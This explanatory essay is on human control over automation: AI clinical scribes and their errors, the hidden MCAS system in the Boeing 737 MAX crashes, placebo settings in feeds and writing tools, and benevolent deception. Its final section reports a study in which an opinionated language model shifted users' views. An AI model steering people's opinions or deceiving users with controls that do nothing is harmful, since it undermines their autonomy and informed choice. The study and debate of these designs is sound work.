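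The design left all the formal powers with the doctors. Senior doctors chose which patients to discuss and decided who received a pump, though at one hospital everyone present voted on the next step. The software could neither schedule an operation nor rule one out. Doctors at the hospital that held votes had already rejected a prediction model they didn't trust. For a year, a nurse practitioner had entered data into a survival model chosen by the cardiologists, and the team had looked at the results in its meetings. The team stopped using the model when two journal articles reported that it was badly miscalibrated.

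### Software that writes the notes

The *ambient scribe*, a more recent kind of background software, records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and approves. As *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* explains, dictation software turns words that a doctor has chosen into text, while a scribe has to interpret a whole conversation. A scribe can therefore leave things out, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up.

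In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual for two months. Physicians using Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5 per cent relative to the control group. Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. Both groups used their scribes in only about a third of visits, which may have diluted the effect. The DAX group still reported less exhaustion and a workload about 40 points lower on a 400-point scale. The Nabla group's improvements on both measures were slightly smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

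In a Wisconsin trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) introduced a third product to 66 clinicians in three waves, so that those still waiting could serve as controls. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1 to 35.4 per cent. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, but professional fulfilment didn't improve significantly. Work outside working hours also seemed to fall, but the reduction was no longer significant when the researchers excluded the top 3 per cent of observations, which they did because their method of standardising the data had produced some false extremes. The reduction in note-writing time held up in a similar check.

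In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two products in turn. Burnout fell with both, but every participant had a scribe, so the trial can't show how much of the fall the scribes caused. The largest comparison, which wasn't randomised, covered 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) reports that those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks, and the time they spent on records outside working hours didn't change significantly.

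The time savings are small relative to the changes in how clinicians feel, and Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of that comparison, said they were unlikely to account fully for the changes in burnout. Talking to a patient without typing may be less tiring. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, ten participants described a greater focus on the patient and less mental strain. But clinicians know whether they have a scribe, and they report their own burnout, so enthusiasm for a new tool could also explain part of the improvement. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pools such studies, rates the evidence as limited and finds that the plausible range of effects in a new setting includes no reduction in burnout.

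Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which AI scribes saved clinicians a modest amount of time but made their notes longer. Some of the work may therefore move to whoever reads the notes.

### What doctors change before they sign

Physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues said they "occasionally" saw clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts, and reported one mild adverse event. HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) describes how Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five standard consultations to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Raters who didn't know which notes were which preferred the human ones in every case. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the software's 20.3. The test doesn't show how well those people would write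 at the end of a full day in clinic, which is when many doctors do their notes.

The accuracy of the final record depends heavily on how doctors correct these drafts. The most detailed figures come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 volunteer physicians to check drafts from their own consultations. Across 356 drafts, the physicians found omissions in 18 per cent and invented content in 11.5 per cent. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3 per cent, contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor hadn't proposed. Another recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. If the same rate held for all 7,545 drafts in the pilot, about 400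 contained an error this serious.

The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed 9 per cent of the words in the median note and left 14.9 per cent of notes as the software had written them. One physician changed an average of 1.9 per cent of the words, while another changed 69.3 per cent.

Like raw override rates, these figures mean little without an error rate. The physicians at Davis had no complaints about 68 per cent of the drafts they checked, far more than the share they left unedited, so the unedited notes alone aren't evidence of carelessness. But Taylor and colleagues don't report how many of the unedited notes contained serious errors. Their error rate also includes only the mistakes physicians noticed when asked to look for them, and physicians may notice fewer during routine work.

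The number of words changed also doesn't show how much a correction matters. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, points out that a scribe can confuse "do" with "don't". Correcting that error changes one word, while a doctor who dislikes the software's style might rewrite half a page without changing its meaning. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* trimmed drafts because they were too wordy or read like a transcript.

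Many of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes are medically important. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues sorted 713 changed passages from 200 edited notes by subject. Forty per cent involved tests, procedures or orders, 27 per cent medication and 26 per cent diagnoses. In one example, a clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose of 500 milligrams. The study included only edited notes, so it doesn't show how often clinicians edit, but it does show that those who edit are often using their medical judgment.

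Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements, because the doctor has to notice that something is missing. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that doctors added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted none, so they noticed some gaps, but nobody counted how many they missed. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Ambient scribes may produce different errors, so the exact figures may not apply to them, but they suggest that review can remove most errors and still miss some.

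### Why the doctor can remain in charge

A doctor can stay in charge of an AI scribe without understanding how it works, just as a driver can with an automatic gearbox. She took part in the conversation and examined the patient, so she can check the draft against what she knows. She can rewrite any sentence before she signs, and if she finds a mistake the next morning, she can usually correct the record before anyone has acted on it. In terms of the checklist for real authority, the process can't continue until she responds, her answer can change the result, and her judgment doesn't depend on the system.

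The scribe also drafts the note after the most important choices, since the doctor has usually decided by then what is wrong and how to treat it. The software does her typing, but she still decides on the treatment. This is the best argument for invisible software in clinics, and the trials give it some support, since clinicians felt less burdened while keeping the final say over their notes.

A doctor's advantage over the software fades as she forgets the conversation. In the Davis pilot, physicians checked drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. A doctor who leaves her notes until Friday may not remember whether Monday's patient mentioned a loss of appetite, and a fluent draft can seem right because she has nothing else to go on. Plausible mistakes are especially easy to miss. One of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the AI scribe recorded her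 as a vegetarian.

A doctor who signs notes without reading them still controls whether they are approved, but her signature can mislead the next doctor, who wasn't in the room. If an approved note wrongly says the patient has diabetes, the second doctor may change a prescription because of it. The first doctor could have caught the mistake from memory, but the second has to find a contradiction elsewhere in the record or think to ask the patient. Correcting the note won't undo the effects of a drug the patient has already taken.

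The company that supplies the scribe also has some control. Afshar and Baumann warn that a vendor can update its product without notice, so a scribe may behave differently in week 15 than in week 2. A doctor who has learned where one version tends to go wrong might check the wrong places after an update. The Wisconsin team can't prevent these changes, so it monitors usage and documentation figures over rolling two-week periods and investigates sudden shifts.

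### When a prediction shapes the decision

The survival chart carries a greater risk than a drafted note because doctors see it before they decide. A cardiologist who has spent a week with the patient may already have a firm opinion, but colleagues meeting the case for the first time see the prediction beside the facts. The chart could then anchor the discussion, pulling everyone's estimates towards its own. Yang and colleagues didn't test for this. They worried more about doctors ignoring the chart, which was reasonable given the history of such tools.

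Even a chart that agrees with the doctors could do harm. If a senior surgeon is wrong and the model makes the same mistake, a nurse who had doubts has to argue against the surgeon and the chart. The decision is also very hard to reverse, because surgeons can't undo the effects of a major operation on a frail patient, and the clinicians described a decision not to implant as usually a death sentence. Doctors therefore need to form their own judgments before they see the chart. The team could show it only after that, as with the judge's risk score, though this would lose some of the convenience that made the design attractive.

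Surgeons told Yang and colleagues that their performance ratings also influenced their decisions. These ratings compare the number of patients who die with the number expected to. A surgeon whose high-risk patients have done badly may need to take some lower-risk ones before accepting another high-risk patient, because insurers might otherwise refuse to pay. Surgeons said that for some heart operations with official risk models, their meetings had come to centre on those models. Doctors still make the decision, but they are not free to ignore a prediction that affects their ratings and income. Hiding or enlarging the chart on the slide would make little difference to that pressure.

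### The cost of interrupting doctors

Making doctors confirm more of what the software writes could reduce the problem of unread notes, but clinicians can fairly object that interruptions also harm care. The review of cognitive workload cites a study in which an alert-based tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, increased clinicians' workload. Andrews says that clinicians already spend the time scribes save on reviewing the drafts. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

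The time saved on documentation leaves little room for extra checks. If a doctor sees 16 patients in an eight-hour day and saves 16 minutes, as in the large American comparison, one more minute of confirmation per patient would use up the whole saving. It would also take attention away from the next patient. People tend to stop reading prompts that appear too often, so a hospital could record more clicks without any more scrutiny.

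The clinicians who saw the heart-pump slides wanted software to slow them down "only when necessary". That is sensible, but somebody has to decide when it is necessary. An AI scribe could highlight new diagnoses, doses and orders. These are among the things clinicians correct most often, and mistakes in them can be dangerous. The doctor would then know where to look first without approving every sentence, but highlighting would do little to catch omissions, because a symptom missing from the note can't be highlighted.

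Hospitals could check notes for omissions without interrupting clinics. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare notes with visit transcripts. If reviewers did this with signed notes as well as drafts, they could measure how many serious errors remain after the doctor's review. Taylor and colleagues also want hospitals to track the share of notes that doctors leave unedited, as a sign of changing vigilance. Hospitals would need the transcript comparison to interpret any change in that share.

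## The Boeing 737 MAX and automation hidden from pilots

When the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, its pilots didn't know about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. False sensor readings triggered it in October 2018 and March 2019, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, because it followed fixed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. But Boeing kept it out of sight for reasons that are common in invisible design, namely that it would run in the background and pilots would have less to learn.

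### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that these changes tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, known as a high *angle of attack*. If the angle is too high, the wings stall and lose lift. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Regulations didn't allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older model that pilots could switch without simulator training.

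MCAS worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or *trim*, the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS ran only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. Its cycle was simple:

1. It read the angle of attack from one sensor.
2. If the reading exceeded a threshold, which depended on speed, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
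3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. If a pilot used the trim switches, it stopped, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

This cycle ends when the sensor works, because the angle of attack falls as the nose drops. If the sensor is stuck on a high reading, the reading stays high however far the nose drops, so MCAS keeps activating. The MAX had a second sensor on the other side of the fuselage, but on each flight MCAS used only the sensor connected to the active one of the two flight-control computers.

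Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down. Flight tests showed that it needed more power at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. This cut the number of uncorrected activations needed to cover the full 4.2 degrees from seven to two. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, so a single activation could take a little over nine seconds.

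On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally interrupts any electric command that trims the nose down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back towards a stall, so Boeing also disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

### Why Boeing left it out of the manual

In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds. That month it also began proposing to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the older 737 should omit MCAS. Boeing argued that the function was automatic, that crews wouldn't normally encounter it, and that they could deal with a failure using procedures they already knew. A US rule also bars manuals from including information "not under the control of the crew". The FAA accepted the proposal, though nobody formally recorded the reasoning in the minutes.

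Leaving some background functions out of a manual is reasonable, because a manual that described all of them would be hard to use in an emergency. But Boeing wrote the manual as if MCAS were outside the crew's control, even though its safety case depended on pilots countering MCAS if it went wrong.

The House transportation committee's Democratic majority judged the omission more harshly. It concluded that Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots and withheld crucial information from the FAA, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds that pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. According to KNKT, Boeing did tell the FAA's flight-test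 staff about the higher limit, but it didn't update the stabiliser safety assessment, so the agency's flight-control specialists may not have known.

### Two Lion Air flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair company had miscalibrated it. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, the standard stall warning. His speed and altitude displays also disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started pushing the nose down.

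The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what to do, and MCAS activated 12 times in that period. The captain then used two *cut-out switches* to disconnect the motor that drives the stabiliser. When he switched the motor back on, the trouble returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. It helped that he had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before take-off and that an off-duty crew on board assisted in the cockpit. But in the aircraft's log he reported only the disagreeing displays and a warning light, not the shaking column or the use of the cut-out switches. Engineers in Jakarta worked on the faults he had listed and released the aircraft.

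A cockpit message reading "AOA DISAGREE" would have pointed the pilots to the sensor. Boeing had intended every MAX to have it, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air hadn't bought. Boeing found the mistake after the MAX entered service, decided it wasn't a safety issue, and scheduled a fix for the next display update.

The next morning a different crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. The captain's column shook again, and the displays disagreed. Less than two minutes after takeoff, the flaps were up and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from running, but retracted them about two minutes later. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 more times in about six minutes, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019),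 a review by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The captain countered these movements with his trim switches and kept control.

Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. He began reading it more than three and a half minutes after the captain first asked for its opening steps. One step required the aircraft to be trimmed and steady, which MCAS prevented. Air traffic controllers also gave the crew eight heading changes, as the pilots had reported a flight-control problem but hadn't declared an emergency.

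The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for about ten. He was soon pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75, but couldn't hold altitude, and all 189 people on board died.

Using the cut-out switches would probably have saved flight 610, as it had saved the previous flight. So the pilots still had causal control, but they didn't know which control to use and had to search for the answer while holding the nose up. Their most natural response, pressing the trim switches, also worked against them because each press reset MCAS. A long press could restore the trim, but a series of short presses left the aircraft a little further nose-down each time.

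### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

In November 2018, Boeing issued a bulletin on nose-down trimming caused by false angle-of-attack readings. The FAA ordered a flight manual revision instructing pilots to set the cut-out switches to cut-out and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Crews therefore had a description of the fault and a remedy four months before the second crash.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees more than the right one. The captain's column shook, and his speed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this. MCAS then activated again, and he fully countered the second movement. The crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them, as the FAA's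 instructions required.

But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the switches had disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the motor was on again. Five seconds later, another automatic nose-down movement began, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

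### The pilot in the safety assessment

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, one that might reduce control or increase the crew's workload but is less serious than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" failure. KNKT explains that a major failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one must be rarer than once in 10 million. The classification determined much of the design, because a major failure didn't require the detailed analyses that might have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

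From a single failure, KNKT estimated that the sensor had failed about once in a million flight hours on the MAX, a rate that would be acceptable for a failure classed as major but not for one classed as hazardous. Over the previous 17 years, however, 737s had 25 stall-warning events, mostly due to these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or roughly one in 10 million. The sensor may therefore have been fairly reliable. The larger mistake was to assume that pilots could manage its failures.

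Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds, during which MCAS would move the stabiliser by only 0.81 degrees. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise the movement from the aircraft's behaviour, the heavier control column or the spinning trim wheel, and would promptly use the trim to relieve the force on the column. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each one.

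To test the hazard, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator, but didn't simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. Its pilots therefore didn't face the shaking column and conflicting displays while the stabiliser moved. The NTSB reports that after Boeing increased MCAS's power, pilots evaluated the hazard again and left its classification unchanged. But KNKT found that no simulation had let MCAS move the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees.

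On flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, so his first response was faster than Boeing had assumed. But he did not use his trim switches until ten seconds after the first activation and eight seconds after the second. KNKT considered the delay understandable because he was reacting to the force on the column and did not know about the software causing it. It also accepted that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said neither crew had reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

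### Automation surprises

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots use cockpit computers, described *automation surprises*, in which an automated system does something that its operators didn't expect and can't readily explain. One common cause is *mode confusion*. A pilot believes the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another, and enters a command that has a different effect in the actual mode. Such a pilot usually knows that the modes exist and can check a display to see which is active. The Lion Air pilots had not been told about MCAS, and their cockpit had no display for it.

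The crews might also have misread what MCAS was doing. They had learned to recognise a *runaway stabiliser* by its continuous movement, but MCAS stopped when they trimmed and then waited five seconds before it could move the stabiliser again. The noise of the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. KNKT thought a crew might even have attributed the movements to the Speed Trim System, which also moves the stabiliser during manual flight.

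Pilots on earlier 737s had long accepted Speed Trim, which also moves the stabiliser automatically, without watching every adjustment. It moves the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did, and a pilot can interrupt its nose-down movements by pulling on the column. Pilots know it exists, and it has a warning light. MCAS kept moving the stabiliser while pilots pulled on the column, and started again after they had corrected the trim. The sensor failure that triggered it also set off other alarms, which drew attention away from the stabiliser.

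These differences didn't all matter equally. The first Lion Air crew survived without knowing about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew died after Boeing and the FAA had published instructions for the fault. Three flights are too few to be conclusive, especially since the crews and the sensor errors differed, but they suggest that telling pilots about MCAS would have given them a better chance without making the design safe. MCAS could keep pushing the nose down because of one false sensor reading, which was dangerous even to a crew with the right procedure.

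### The dispute over the crews

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Most concerned the design, the manuals or maintenance, but the ninth included the crew's flying, use of checklists and communication. The first officer's instructors had noted that he had difficulty handling the aircraft and finding the right checklist. KNKT's chairman nevertheless said that everything pointed back to the manufacturer, as quoted in The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued lion air crash*.

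The Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone for the second crash, and French and American investigators objected. *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023) calls this a rare split between safety authorities. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments because the Ethiopians had left them out of their report, and complained that the investigation paid too little attention to human performance. *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* (Aviation Week) reports that some people involved in the investigation considered the pilots' performance even more important than the design.

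Blame easily falls on the people nearest the controls, so investigators should be careful about faulting the crew. But their analysis should still include what the crew did. If trained pilots trim too little or turn a motor back on, designers need to know, because the next crew may do the same. The NTSB had already argued in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error. On that view, investigators can find that a crew made mistakes and still hold the manufacturer responsible for a design in which those mistakes were fatal.

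### What Boeing changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months, as Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* recounts. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, MCAS stays off and the pilots receive an alert. MCAS can now activate only once in response to a false reading, and Boeing says pilots can always overcome its maximum movement with the control column. Boeing also said it was adding the missing information to its manuals and training.

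The redesigned MCAS still activates without the pilot's approval. This is reasonable because a pilot close to a stall has little time to answer a confirmation prompt, and the new limits let her override the software by responding as she normally would. The NTSB remained concerned about the certification process, which manufacturers were still using for other aircraft. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could trigger before assuming that a crew would respond correctly.

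## Settings without effect and writing assistants that steer

The MAX pilots had switches that could disconnect the stabiliser motor, but they didn't know they needed them. People also make the opposite mistake and trust a control that does nothing. Both mistakes are possible because feeling in control is different from being able to change what happens. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this feeling the *sense of agency*, and says that people can feel they did something they didn't do, or do something without feeling responsible for it. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) gives everyday examples. People bet more on a gamble when they start it themselves, even at the same odds, while people at a Ouija board feel less in control of the pointer than they are.

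A designer who wants users to feel in control can therefore give them control, or only the feeling of it.

### How much help people accept

Coyle and colleagues used a time-perception effect called *intentional binding* to measure people's sense of control without asking them about it. When someone presses a button that causes a beep, she tends to perceive the two as closer together in time than they were. If a machine moves her finger for her, the gap tends to seem longer than it was. Psychologists treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of control.

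In one experiment, 18 people caused a beep either by pressing a key or by tapping their own forearm. The beep always followed a quarter of a second later, so they had practically the same control over it either way. But the perceived gap between action and beep shrank by 109 milliseconds when they tapped their arm and by only 43 when they pressed the key.

The second experiment varied how much a computer helped. Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit either a left or a right target, whichever they liked. Software pulled the cursor towards the nearest target, and the researchers set the strength of the pull. Each hit caused a beep after a short delay, and the participant then estimated how long the delay was. A negative error means that the participant judged the delay to be shorter than it was, which suggests a stronger sense of control.

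| Help from the software | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 milliseconds |
| Mild | −16.3 milliseconds |
| Medium | +9.9 milliseconds |
| High | +4.5 milliseconds |

The researchers compared each level of help with the next and found a significant difference only between mild and medium. They had expected a gradual decline. People seemed to accept some help without losing their sense of control, and then lost much of it at once. At the highest level, the cursor kept moving to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse. People had less control there than at the medium level, but their estimates didn't reflect this.

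Many people in pilot tests had missed the differences between levels, but participants' comments in the main experiment suggest that they noticed even the mild pull, so the help wasn't really hidden. That is good news for designers, because it means people can know about help and still feel that the action is theirs. The software almost never had a chance to pull towards the wrong target, so the experiment doesn't show how a wrong guess by a helpful system affects that feeling. With only 24 participants, whose estimates varied widely, the experiment could also have missed a small decline between the other levels.

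Estimates of milliseconds may also not capture what people mean by control. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) repeated the forearm test and again found a stronger effect for skin than for a button. But when people played a simple game with the same devices, they didn't report more control with skin than with the button, and they played better with the button. The paper also cites studies that found no correlation between such time measures and people's own reports, and others in which people showed the effect for actions they had only watched. The pointing experiment is therefore decent evidence that help changes how an action feels, but weaker evidence that users would say they had lost control.

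### A slider that shuffled the feed

Users can hardly tell when a social media setting does nothing. Someone who presses "See fewer posts like this" doesn't know what she would have seen otherwise. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people an experimental news feed with a control setting that either worked or behaved randomly. Viewers were more satisfied when they had a setting, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

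In the 2018 study, the gain from a placebo slider was about one point on a seven-point scale, which is a lot for a slider that shuffles posts. But viewers saw only ten posts at a time and had to move the slider to see new ones, so even a random slider was useful.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, ran a larger test, with Vaccaro on the team. They drew on a random sample of American households and analysed 762 people, each of whom browsed a Twitter feed for one minute. The feed scrolled without end, so nobody needed a slider to see more. The researchers assigned people to five versions:

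- a chronological feed with no setting
- a shuffled feed with no setting
- a feed with a working slider, which filtered posts by their number of likes
- a feed with a placebo slider, which divided the posts at random
- a feed with a button that merely swapped the first two threads.

The largest gap in average satisfaction, between the working-slider and shuffled-feed groups, was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. One reason the gaps were so small is that most people ignored the controls. Only 28 per cent of those with the placebo slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 per cent. The working slider produced a similar rise, so people apparently didn't learn from a minute's use which kind they had.

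The extra versions helped explain why the placebo had any effect. The swap button tested whether people simply enjoy clicking, and the shuffled feed tested whether they like variety. Neither pleased people to any practical degree. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people who used a slider expected it to improve the feed and judged the feed accordingly. They inferred this partly by elimination, because asking people what they expect can change their expectations. Participants also chose whether to use the slider, and although the researchers adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, the two groups may differ in other ways.

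A follow-up with 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds found similarly small effects on satisfaction. People who had a slider but left it alone felt more in control than people without one, but weren't any happier with the feed. The researchers suspect that "I felt in control" has two meanings, roughly "I could have changed this" and "I did change this". A placebo slider doesn't affect the feed, so a user who believes either is mistaken.

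In *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) found that letting people appeal moderation decisions didn't make the platform seem fairer or more accountable to them. Outside the laboratory, her participants mostly ignored the settings and improvised, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want, which was a crude control but one they could see working.

### Menus for writers

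Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, tested placebo controls on writers. Eighteen people, half of them professionals, each spent 15 minutes with one of three AI writing assistants and then gave an interview. The researchers wanted the assistants to differ only in appearance, so all three used the same language model to continue the user's text. One looked like a chat partner and one like a magic quill. The third, Autowrite, had menus for tone and style and sliders for "Creativity" and "Verbosity", none of which had any effect on the text.

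Six people used Autowrite. An AI consultant said that being able to adjust the parameters made users more confident. A novelist said that the more control he had over such a program, the less he would resist using it. But a prop master turned down the verbosity and creativity settings halfway through and noticed that "it didn't really seem to do much of anything". Six interviews can't show how common each reaction is, but they show that the same non-working sliders can reassure one person and put off another.

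Carrera and colleagues think the vague labels contributed to the illusion. Nobody knows what a paragraph with a creativity of 70 should look like. A language model can also give a different continuation each time, so a user who moves the slider and sees new text has some reason to think the slider caused it. She could test this by trying both ends of the slider several times on the same opening, but few people do that in the middle of a story.

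The writers could still delete or rewrite anything, and one participant who used the chat version said she was "obviously still in control" because she had done so. They could also influence the next suggestion through the text they had already written, but only five of the 18 mentioned this, so the menus, which had no effect, drew attention away from a control that worked.

The study's title comes from a story another novelist told when describing what it takes to feel that a text is one's own. In his telling, people who bought pancake mix in the 1950s felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the makers told them to add an egg, which the mix didn't need.

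### The case for kind deceptions

Dummy controls are also common outside computers. Smithsonian Magazine reports that New York deactivated its pedestrian-crossing buttons long ago and that many office thermostats are probably fakes. The article also gives the argument for such controls, that a button with no effect on the traffic lights can still affect the mind of the person waiting.

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) made the general case for benevolent deception, which they define as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. They complained that researchers had concentrated on stamping out malicious deception and ignored the kind that helps people. A fake power-up in a game might qualify as benevolent, since players want to have fun and it seems to make the game more absorbing. The case is stronger where people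 would accept the deception if asked beforehand. In a 2013 survey cited by Hsu and colleagues, 76 per cent of people found a placebo treatment acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, although about 21 per cent thought placebos were never acceptable.

Hsu and colleagues add two more difficult examples. A platform might quietly ignore a request for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder, or tell someone who has been scrolling through bad news for hours that there is nothing new to see. Both users might be grateful later. But the platform would have to diagnose them correctly, and a user who didn't know about the intervention couldn't correct a mistake.

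Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* contrasts the paper with an older tradition, the principles of the industrial designer Dieter Rams, who held that a good product doesn't manipulate people with promises it can't keep. Hsu and colleagues also think placebo settings on social media are rarely ethical. People use their feeds for different purposes, so one deception is unlikely to suit everybody, and someone who reads the news there may need to know which posts are really popular. As a warning, they cite Facebook, which let users share data with "Friends Only" but still passed the data to outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit ended in a $5 billion settlement.

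One way to judge the harm of a fake control is to ask what the person would have done if she had known the truth. The pedestrian would have waited for the light anyway, so the dummy button does her very little harm. The office worker might have phoned the building manager, who could have turned up the heating. *Smithsonian Magazine* suggests that the fake thermostat exists to prevent those calls. By believing that it works, she loses an effective way to change the temperature. The same may be true of the feed users who blamed themselves, since people who think they have set a slider badly have no reason to complain to the company.

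Privacy settings are riskier still. In research that Hsu and colleagues cite, people given finer control over their personal information chose to share more of it. That may be a reasonable choice if the settings work, but if they don't, a false sense of control leads people to expose more of their information.

Some medical placebos still help patients who know what they are taking, so a setting without effect might not always need to deceive its users. But few people seem likely to enjoy a slider they know does nothing, and designers can more easily give them a modest control that works. Even then, people don't always prefer the option that makes them feel most in control. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, tested changes to the TikTok feed, and participants preferred page-by-page scrolling although its measured effects were among the subtler ones.

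### Assistants with an opinion

Someone who writes with an AI assistant may finish with an opinion that somebody else chose for her, even though she can usually reject every word it suggests. That control works, so by most of the earlier criteria she is in charge of the text.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People who had the assistant were more likely to favour its side, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

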